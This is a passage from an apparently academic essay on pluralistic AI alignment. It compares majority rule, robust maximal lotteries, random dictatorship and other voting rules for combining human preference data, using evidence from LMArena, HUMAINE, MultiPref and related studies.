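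When 51% of raters speak English, the Spanish speakers always get model 1, although 80% of them prefer model 3 to it. A developer who recruits slightly too many English speakers would not see this in the pooled result.

### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is to choose a lottery that does reasonably well over a range of group weights. The range has a radius ρ between 0 and 1. It contains every set of weights that can be reached from the observed ones by moving at most a share ρ of the total weight between groups. A robust lottery p maximises

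the minimum over w and q of Σ w_k p(i) M_k(i,j) q(j),

where w_k is the weight of group k, M_k(i,j) is the margin of model i over model j within that group, and q is the opponent's lottery. At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1 the weight can all go to one group, so the rule looks only at the group with the worst result, however small it is. The worst-off-group objective ignores group size in the same way, but it needs utilities, whereas a robust lottery needs only comparisons and group labels.

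Finding a robust lottery is a linear program. Fix a lottery and one opposing model. The most damaging weights take weight from the groups in which the lottery does best against that opponent and give it to the group in which it does worst. When ρ is no larger than the smallest group's share, and the largest group has room to grow by ρ, the outcome is simply

average margin − ρ × (margin in the best group − margin in the worst group).

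The lottery's guaranteed margin is its lowest margin against any opposing model under the worst group weights. Mixtures of opponents need no separate check, because a mixture never does more damage than its most damaging member. The linear program looks for the lottery with the highest guaranteed margin, using one constraint per opponent to keep the guarantee at or below the lottery's margin against that opponent under the worst weights. A linear program can't contain the search for those weights directly, so Khalaf and colleagues replace it with its dual, an equivalent maximisation that the solver handles with the rest of the program. The program's size grows with the number of models times the number of groups, and it can include other linear conditions, such as a limit on average cost.

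In the example with two languages, the robust lottery at ρ = 1 gives model 1 two thirds of the probability, model 2 one third and model 3 nothing. Its worst margin is −0.2, a 40% win rate, which occurs among English speakers against model 1 and among Spanish speakers against model 3. Always choosing model 1 would win only 20% of the time among Spanish speakers against model 3. Oddly, the lottery picks model 2 a third of the time even though 80% of each group prefers model 1 to model 2, because model 2 beats model 3. The lottery limits how badly its choices can lose to any alternative within each group, but it doesn't guarantee that each group gets the model it prefers.

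The same calculation works when the candidates are two responses to a prompt. Suppose one group unanimously prefers y1 and a smaller group unanimously prefers y2. The table gives the probability of y2.

| Radius ρ | Groups of 60% and 40% | Groups of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The minority gets nothing until the radius ρ is large enough to turn it into a majority, and its share then rises gradually. Small minorities therefore benefit only when ρ is large, and the rule may then give them far more than their proportional share.

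The robust lottery does not help minorities inside a group at any radius, so which minorities it can protect depends on how the developer chooses the groups. Khalaf and colleagues prove that a candidate gets all the probability if it never trails a rival in any group and is strictly ahead of each rival in at least one group. If every language group contains the same 40% of dissenters, the robust lottery gives their preferred candidate no probability, just as the maximal lottery does.

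Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for choosing the radius ρ from the data, to allow for error in the estimated group weights. For four groups and 37,109 votes, it gives a radius of only about 0.025 at 95% confidence. A larger radius needs another justification, such as an expected change in who uses the system or a judgement that small groups deserve protection. The formula also treats the margins within each group as known, although on LMArena they are the least reliable part of the data.

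### What the votes show about models

At the largest radius, the lottery on LMArena spreads from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone to a mix that also includes DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues tested lotteries on a held-out fifth of the votes. As ρ grew, the win rate rose in the worst-served groups and fell modestly in the best-served ones. The gap between the win rate on the votes used to choose the lottery and on the held-out votes fell from about 6% to about 2%. A single model that looks best in one set of votes probably got a little lucky in that set, and spreading the probability over several models averages out some of that luck.

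Chance may also explain part of the improvement for the worst-served groups. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so the held-back fifth of the Chinese votes contains only about two votes per pair. If the score is the result against the strongest opponent in those votes, a single model will often do badly against some opponent by chance, and a mixture will do so less often. The mixture would then score higher even if every language group had identical preferences.

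Khalaf and colleagues measure disagreement between language groups with a reversal rate, the chance that two randomly drawn votes on a pair of models come from groups whose majorities favour different models. The table gives the five highest rates, with each group's number of votes in brackets.

| Pair | Reversal rate | Prefer the first model | Prefer the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Opus 4 | 47% | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) |
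| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | 45% | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) |
| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) |
| Qwen3 30B, Sonnet 3.7 | 42% | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) |

Each of these rates equals 2s(1 − s), where s is the share of votes cast by the groups on one side, so it can't exceed 50%. A rate of 47% is therefore close to the maximum and doesn't mean that 47% of voters disagree. The rate also doesn't depend on the size of each group's majority, so a 51–49 majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

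The majorities in each language other than English rest on only 5 to 30 votes. If 60% of Chinese speakers truly preferred one model, a sample of five would still show a majority for the other about 32% of the time. The table also lists the most extreme of 253 pairs. If two models were exactly tied in every language, chance alone would put English on one side and the other three languages on the opposite side about one time in eight, which is the pattern in the first four rows. Groups may well differ on these pairs, but the table isn't enough to establish that.

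HUMAINE, a dataset from the research platform Prolific, has more information about the voters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a study of 23,404 people in the US and the UK, recruited by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, with the same messages going to both, and then chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model that separates the effects of these three traits. It also pulls group differences that have little data behind them towards the average, which makes it less vulnerable to noise than raw majorities.

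Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34, but fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth in that age group in the UK. In a fitted statistical model of this kind, the top-ranked language model beats all the others, so the maximal lottery would always pick Gemini for the whole population and Magistral for young Americans. However, many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so some of the average shift in rank probably comes from near-ties changing order.

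Khalaf and colleagues applied robust lotteries to HUMAINE with voters grouped by ethnicity. As on LMArena, the worst-served groups gained and the best-served groups lost a little. The researchers repeated the test with voters grouped by politics but not by age, which divides these voters most.

### From models to single responses

A model's margin over another is an average over all the prompts voters wrote, whereas Nash training solves a separate game for each prompt. If everyone prefers model A's answer on 60% of prompts and model B's on the other 40%, a maximal lottery over the two models always picks A, so everyone gets the worse answer 40% of the time. Nash training with both answers as candidates would pick the answer everyone prefers on each prompt.

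Averaging over prompts can also hide disagreement among raters. If 60% of raters prefer model A's answer on half of the prompts and 60% prefer model B's on the other half, the two models tie overall, but on each prompt 40% of raters disagree with the majority.

This matters for LMArena because its language groups never judged the same answers. Polish speakers may prefer a model because it writes better Polish or because they ask about different things, and in either case they might still agree with English speakers about the same response. A language model can also detect the language of a prompt, so under Nash training Polish speakers would in effect vote among themselves on Polish prompts, provided the preference model had learned their preferences accurately. Groups that write in the same language, such as the ethnic, political and age groups in HUMAINE, are not separated this way unless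 the model has information about who is asking.

The same algebra applies to models and responses, because the margin table works the same way for both. A robust lottery over responses would therefore limit the effect of small changes in group weights. However, the win rates and reversal rates measured for models do not apply to responses. To learn how often a thin majority would shut out a minority's response, we need several raters to judge the same pair of responses.

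### Raters who judge the same responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual judgments behind two preference datasets that had been released only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Annotators chose different sides on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

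People also contradict themselves, so a split vote may contain no real disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate applied here, and each person had a stable preference but sometimes picked the wrong response at random, the error rate would be about 15%. Four annotators who all truly preferred the same response would then split 47% of the time, more often than the annotators in MultiPref did. This is only a rough comparison, because the tasks differ and the filter removes some splits, but it means we can't tell from the 39% figure alone how much of the splitting is disagreement and how much is error.

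Better evidence comes from pairs on which some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, since random slips are less likely to explain these splits. Such pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement, often finding more than one. They attributed disagreement at least partly to differences in length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and to factual errors or broken outputs, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and their own labels agreed only moderately with one another.

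Differences in taste over length or format could produce a persistent minority more easily than differences over politics or religion, because every answer has a length and a format. If 40% of raters consistently prefer short answers, they could lose on most prompts. *Beyond Consensus* reports earlier findings that individual annotators have stable biases, which makes this plausible. Neither source reports how often the same raters are in the losing minority.

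If every rater errs 15% of the time, a true 60–40 split appears as 57–43. The same side is still ahead, so with enough raters the maximal lottery over two responses would not change. But with only three to five raters per pair, error and chance will often put the wrong side ahead.

Demographic groups account for only some of the division. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and safety. Agreement was low in every dataset, between 0.24 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Age predicted ratings of toxicity well, and race predicted ratings of politeness. In the safety dataset, which had 123 ratings for each item and the lowest agreement, demographics predicted little. A developer who protects only demographic groups,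 with a robust lottery or sortition, would miss much of the disagreement about safety.

### Preferences that the candidates never test

Raters can express a preference only between the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested whether ordinary candidate responses give people enough to disagree about. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. For each prompt, the researchers prepared three responses along a scale of values, one at each end and one in the middle, and added a default answer from a Llama model. Most of the scales ran either from secular to traditional values or from self-expression to economic and physical security.

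In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales but are most concentrated near the middle. This suggests that the middle response would often be the Condorcet winner, because people at either end probably prefer it to the opposite extreme. The maximal lottery would then always select the middle response, giving people at both ends their second choice. The survey can't confirm this because it recorded only each person's favourite of four responses, not their full ranking. A person whose average lies in the middle may also have alternated between the extremes.

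The researchers then put the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers almost all fell on the secular and self-expression side, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When a model produced four candidates by ordinary random sampling, the set contained a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and a security-oriented one 30%. A rater who wanted a traditional answer usually couldn't vote for one, and no voting rule can correct this because it can only choose among the responses in the set.

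PRISM has the same weakness, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the most diverse preference dataset openly available before theirs. Four standard training methods struggled to move a model towards any of the four sets of values when they used PRISM's original responses, which come from 21 models. The methods did better when a single model wrote all the candidates and was told to produce four responses representing diverse values. That instruction raised the share of candidate sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with a security-oriented one from 30% to 53%. An experiment that trained a Nash method on PRISM's comparisons could therefore show little conflict between groups just because the candidates were alike.

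The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and many people judged several conversations. This overlap would let researchers count how often the same raters lose.

### What developers disclose

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that majority-vote labels are standard practice for reward models. NVIDIA removed pairs with high disagreement from its public release of HelpSteer2, so raters agree more in the released data than in the original data. NVIDIA's reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward also uses aggregated labels.

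Bradley-Terry reward models are overconfident on close calls. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained two of them on MultiPref and tested them on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On average, the model trained on majority votes gave its favoured response a 66% chance of winning, and the one trained on every individual judgment gave 58%. Both did slightly worse than chance at identifying pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response did only slightly better than chance.

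Replacing human raters with a language model judge doesn't recover information about their disagreement. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73% of those on which they agreed. If developers use such verdicts as the payoffs in Nash training, a prompt that divides people will look much like one that doesn't.

Halpern and colleagues cite works from 2020 to 2024 to show that prominent deployments use majority-vote labels, but these works are weak evidence of what developers do in 2026. Their survey cites six other methods in the same family as NLHF and mentions "deployed NLHF" in passing, but it doesn't name a released model that uses a Nash objective. It is unclear whether any developer has put such a model into public use.

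## Arguments for and against majority rule in pluralistic alignment

Raters often disagree about the same pair of responses, and under majority rule the smaller side loses. Whether that side has a fair complaint depends on the purpose of the vote. Developers may use a vote to guess what an unknown user wants, to find the correct answer to a factual question, or to choose a rule that will apply to everyone.

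### The case for majority rule

Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that when a majority prefers blue, "that is what the LLM should return". They cite Condorcet's 1785 essay for the view that a Condorcet winner represents the voters and can count as a consensus choice. They write that a method that always returns this winner will "best reflect the interests of the population".

"Consensus" describes some Condorcet winners better than others. In the example with three political answers, C is the consensus choice in the ordinary sense because nobody ranks it last, but an answer that 51% love and 49% hate is also a Condorcet winner. Replacing either with any other single answer would displease more raters than it pleased. This argument for majority rule counts each rater once and doesn't require anyone to judge whose reasons are better.

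In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May made the idea precise for two options. He considered rules that take everyone's votes and return either a winner or a tie, and he set these conditions:

- Every voter counts equally.
- The rule treats both options alike, so swapping their names swaps the result.
- If a is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards a, then a wins.

With two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that counts voters equally, treats the options alike, and ensures that an extra vote for an option breaks a tie in its favor and never hurts it. If voters count equally, the result depends only on the vote totals. If the rule also treats the options alike, equal totals must produce a tie. One more vote for an option then puts it ahead, and further votes for it keep it ahead.

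May's theorem covers only rules that name a winner or declare a tie, but a language model can give response a 60% of the time and response b 40%. Random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of a randomly drawn rater, treats raters and responses equally, as majority rule does. Under random dictatorship, every extra vote for a raises a's probability, whereas under majority rule a rise in a's support from 60% to 61% changes nothing. May's theorem is therefore a good argument for majority rule when the model must settle on one answer, but a weak one when its answers can vary.

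With three or more responses, the main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem that Brandl and Brandt restate for finite numbers of voters. Among rules that treat voters equally and meet a few mild technical conditions, the maximal lottery is the only one with both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Population-consistency means that if two separate groups of raters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Without it, a developer could find the same winner among American raters and among Indian raters, but a different winner after pooling them. Composition-consistency stops paraphrases of one answer from affecting the other answers. It also requires the paraphrases to share their answer's probability as they would if they were the only options.

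Random dictatorship is population-consistent but not composition-consistent, so the theorem is a reason to prefer the maximal lottery only if we want composition-consistency. Suppose b1 and b2 are two versions of answer b, and 60% of raters rank answer a first, then b2, then b1, while 40% rank b1 first, then b2, then a. Random dictatorship gives 60% to a, 40% to b1 and nothing to b2. Composition-consistency would instead divide b's 40% in proportion to a vote between its two versions, in which b2 leads by 60 to 40, so b2 would get 24% and b1 16%. The property therefore gives people who want neither version of b a say in which version its supporters get. That is sensible if b1 contains an error, but harder to defend if b is a religious minority's answer and b2 is the wording that outsiders find more comfortable.

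The maximal lottery and random dictatorship also both resist copies. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. In a vote by first choices, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The maximal lottery still always picks the Chinese restaurant, and random dictatorship still picks it 52% of the time. The maximal lottery's practical advantage is that it needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect.

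Majority rule ignores how strongly raters feel, which can reduce welfare, as described earlier, but also limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who score a response out of ten. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to what she wants. The median stays at 6 whatever she reports. A pairwise vote limits her in the same way, since she can only vote against the response once. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that majoritarian rules risk a "tyranny of the majority" and utilitarian rules risk "fanatical influence".

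### Repeated losses and unelected raters

A common defence of majority rule is that people who lose today may win tomorrow, but this fails for a persistent minority. Bargaining reduces the problem in legislatures, because a minority can support others on issues it cares little about in return for help on the one it cares about most. Raters cannot bargain this way, because they never meet and NLHF treats each prompt as a separate game. For example, a rater who would give up every vote about formatting for one vote about religion cannot make that trade.

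Sharing is also easier for a model than in an election because questions repeat. An election may have one seat to fill, but a model can receive the same question from thousands of users and divide its answers among the camps. This only partly meets an objection from Conitzer and colleagues, who write that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question, because any one answer will omit relevant considerations on one side. A user who asks once still gets one camp's answer, which omits considerations on the other side.

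People who lose an election can also still argue their case and win the next one. If a widely used model leaves a view out of every answer, fewer people come across that view, and developers recruit the next raters from those same people. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, calls the broader danger value lock-in. She imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, an early meeting on artificial intelligence, had built AI and aligned it with the values of their time. Its continued use would have entrenched views that most people now regard as repressive. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also warn that a static method may become outdated, and want future versions to update continuously. Updating works less well if the model has already influenced the raters.

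Majority rule gets much of its authority from voters being bound by the result, but raters are mostly paid workers whom a developer or contractor recruited. Conitzer and colleagues start instead from a "stakeholder population", meaning everyone the system affects, and note that some stakeholders, such as small children, would need others to represent them. Sortition can bring a panel closer to a chosen population, but somebody still has to choose the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about models that copy a population's spread of opinion. The target could be global users, a local community, experts or marginalised groups, and existing inequalities shape the opinions that any survey records. The choice of population matters even more under majority rule, because a small change in the mix of raters can reverse the winner.

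### Which questions need a vote

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that when people disagree strongly, AI developers could sometimes build separate systems for different groups, just as a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up. Developers could make one system per country, or collect everyone's feedback first and then form groups. Conitzer and colleagues also note that splitting may divide people unnecessarily, that a body such as the US federal government may need one system for all citizens, and that separate systems with different goals may come into conflict. A single model that adapts to each user avoids some of these problems.

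When a user wants a short bedtime story, the choice affects hardly anyone else, so other people's votes are useful only while the model doesn't know what she wants. If users resemble raters and there are two possible answers, the majority's answer is the best guess. That guess is wrong for a user with minority tastes, but the model can correct it by asking her, so this doesn't require a different voting rule. With three answers, the best guess may differ from the maximal lottery's choice. In the political example, the maximal lottery chooses C because C wins every pairwise comparison, but L is a random user's favourite 40% of the time and C only 25%.

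The same issue arises at a larger scale for organisations. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) warns that training on aggregated preferences may encode one consensus set of values, while an organisation needs a model that follows its own. In one domain it tested, models were about equally accurate even though they differed widely in how well their decision process matched the intended one. An organisation that checks only the outputs could therefore fail to notice whose values the model applies.

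Halpern and colleagues note that adapting a model to each user can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to restrict how far it goes. Any such restriction would apply to all users. Rules about which requests the model refuses also apply to everyone, because answers about weapons or someone's home address can harm people who never used the model. Sorensen and colleagues similarly describe customisation as taking place within guardrails.

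The case for majority rule is strongest for these shared rules, because sharing the outcome by lottery works badly. If 5% of raters want the model to answer a dangerous request and a proportional rule gives them that share of responses, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. Under majority rule, the model refuses every time. The maximal lottery has the same weakness when preferences form a cycle. If raters' preferences cycle among refusing, answering partly and answering fully, and the lottery gives each option a third, five attempts produce at least one full answer 87% of the time. For refusals, developers would need to break the cycle and apply one policy consistently.

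Majority rule can also let most raters restrict what others may ask. Suppose 60% of raters vote that the model should refuse to explain a minority's religious practice. This rule would mainly restrict people who want to ask about the practice, and it would protect nobody from an obvious harm. We could limit voting to rules that protect third parties, but people also disagree about what counts as harm. If the majority also decides that question, the limit does little to protect the minority. Constitutions put some rights beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, and a developer could do the same before collecting votes.

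On factual questions, a wrong answer deserves no share of the responses. The classic argument for majority rule here is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. The argument is also weaker when raters follow the same guidelines or share the same sources, because their judgments are not independent. Conitzer and colleagues question whether evaluators with different levels of experience should have equal votes. They cite work by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, whose 1982 result gives a rater who is right with probability p the weight log(p/(1 − p)). One rater who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time.

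### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

| Form | What the model does | Can a maximal lottery provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Yes, if raters prefer such a response |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a requested perspective | Yes, if the raters judge faithfulness well |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Rarely |

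A maximal lottery fails the distributional standard whenever raters disagree and there is a Condorcet winner. In a cycle it can match the population's first choices, as it does for Ana, Bob and Carla, but unequal margins usually prevent this. The failure matters most when researchers use a model to simulate a population or to test a survey before running it. Sorensen and colleagues don't want distributional pluralism in every application, because it also reproduces harmful opinions and random variation may be unwelcome in customer support.

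Ordinary alignment training already moves models away from this standard. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in several countries, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from the US public was 0.37 before alignment training and 0.53 afterwards. For comparison, the American and Japanese publics were 0.26 apart. Almost every other pair of models they tested showed the same kind of increase. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the voting rule, and the reference policy and regularisation strength could also have contributed.

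For steerable pluralism, a request such as "answer as a Catholic theologian would" is another prompt with its own comparisons and its own maximal lottery. The weakness is that most raters may not know the perspective they are judging. Suppose 5% of raters are Catholic, and 60% of the rest choose an answer that matches their stereotype of Catholic teaching. That answer gets at least 57% of the votes and wins, even if every Catholic rejects it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes risk flattening the people they describe, and majority judging can add to that risk.

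Developers can reduce the problem of minority groups being outvoted by letting members of a group judge the answers given in the group's name. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models and Group Preference Optimization, both of which adapt a model to a user or group with little information. But if the group itself uses majority rule, its own dissenters are outvoted, as the whole group was before.

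### When an answer with several views wins

Suppose a prompt has two one-sided answers, A and B, and a third answer, M, that presents both views. If everyone prefers her own side's answer to M, and M to the other side's, A wins whenever its supporters are a majority. M can win if some of A's supporters like hearing both sides. Let a share p of raters, more than half, support A, and suppose all of B's supporters prefer M to A. M then beats A if the share of A's supporters who prefer M is greater than

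1 − 1/(2p).

| Raters who support A | Share of them who must prefer M |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |

M also beats B, because A's supporters are a majority and prefer M to B. On closely divided questions, a few open-minded raters are enough to make M the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery then gives M all the probability. Every answer then includes the minority's view, which the same rule would otherwise have excluded.

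When no view has majority support, a compromise answer M can beat every one-sided answer even if no rater ranks M first. Suppose 40% of raters hold one view, 35% another and 25% a third, and all of them rank their own side's answer first and M second. M then beats the three one-sided answers head-to-head with 60%, 65% and 75% of the vote.

This protection still depends on the majority's tastes. Sorensen and colleagues write that RLHF may produce such answers to the extent that users prefer them, but that people's preference for assertive answers may work against this. Raters may also reject M because it is longer, or because it gives a weak position equal standing. The second objection is sometimes right, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. M is also impossible for some requests, such as when a user wants a one-word answer or an agent has to book one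 flight.

Raters also decide how M treats each view. Suppose 45% of raters want the answer to cover only A's case, 15% want 70% of it to cover A's case, 10% want an even split, and 30% want only B's case. If raters like an answer less the further its balance is from their ideal, the winning answer gives A's case 70% of the space, which is the median rater's ideal. If 4% of raters hold another view and most of the others prefer a shorter answer, an answer that omits that view wins. Overton pluralism would include the view if it counted as reasonable.

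Conitzer and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a multi-winner voting rule picks a few responses that together represent the raters, and the system merges them into one reply, for example as a list. If the rule is proportional, a large enough minority gets its view into the reply even if the majority doesn't want it there. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce such replies directly, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another model to summarise them. This training also solves a practical problem for NLHF, which is that M can't win if the model never generates it.

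### Making the vote explicit

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, though not majority rule in particular, to decide who gives feedback and how to combine it. They say developers already aggregate preferences, often without examining how, and warn that ad hoc methods may marginalise significant groups. They expect social choice theory to lead to fairer systems, more accurate answers to factual questions and wider public acceptance.

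One reply is that social choice theory offers many rules, and they often disagree. In an example from the same paper, 23 voters rank three options, with 12 preferring A to B, 13 preferring B to C and 15 preferring C to A. The first three results in the table are from the paper, and the other two follow from the same rankings.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda | C |
| Instant runoff | A |
| Ranked pairs | B |
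| Maximal lottery | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% |
| Random dictatorship | B 39%, A 35%, C 26% |

Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. When majority preferences form a cycle, ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in it. These rules can pick different winners, so choosing social choice theory doesn't settle the outcome, although it does force developers to say which rule they use and why. Conitzer and colleagues accept that someone has to work out which of the field's traditional requirements suit AI.

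Freedman, also an author of that paper, has since proposed a system that uses an explicit vote. It learns a small set of reward functions from many people's comparisons and represents each person as a weighted mix of those functions. For each prompt, the language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, new people can join the jury by answering a small set of questions, without the developer having to retrain the language model. Freedman argues that anyone can audit such a vote, whereas a single reward model hides how people's preferences were combined.

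She tested the idea on three questions, using simulated jurors whose moral priorities she set by hand to resemble those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of the three cases where the jury mixed all the centuries. The choice of rule mattered most where disagreement was greatest, though three questions and simulated jurors are weak evidence. On gender equality and marriage, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule usually selected the response for the mixed jury that twentieth-century juries favoured, while instant runoff usually selected the sixteenth-century favourite.

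Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-copies of a response don't change its outcome, but instant runoff can eliminate a compromise. In the example with three political answers, it removes C because C has the fewest first-place votes. L then beats R by 65% to 35%, although 60% of raters prefer C to L. The maximal lottery picks C and also resists exact copies. Freedman's design allows developers to swap in another rule, but any rule that picks a single winner leaves the outvoted jurors with nothing on that prompt. If the vote is open, those jurors can see how often they lose.

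Freedman also bounds how far a jury's values can drift from the public's. If values move by at most δ per period and the jury keeps members from the last ω periods, members from earlier periods add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. Sampling error and mistakes in estimating each juror's values add to this distance. A longer window makes the jury larger but less current. The bound covers the jury's mix of values but not errors in the result, because under majority rule a tiny drift can reverse a 51–49 vote.
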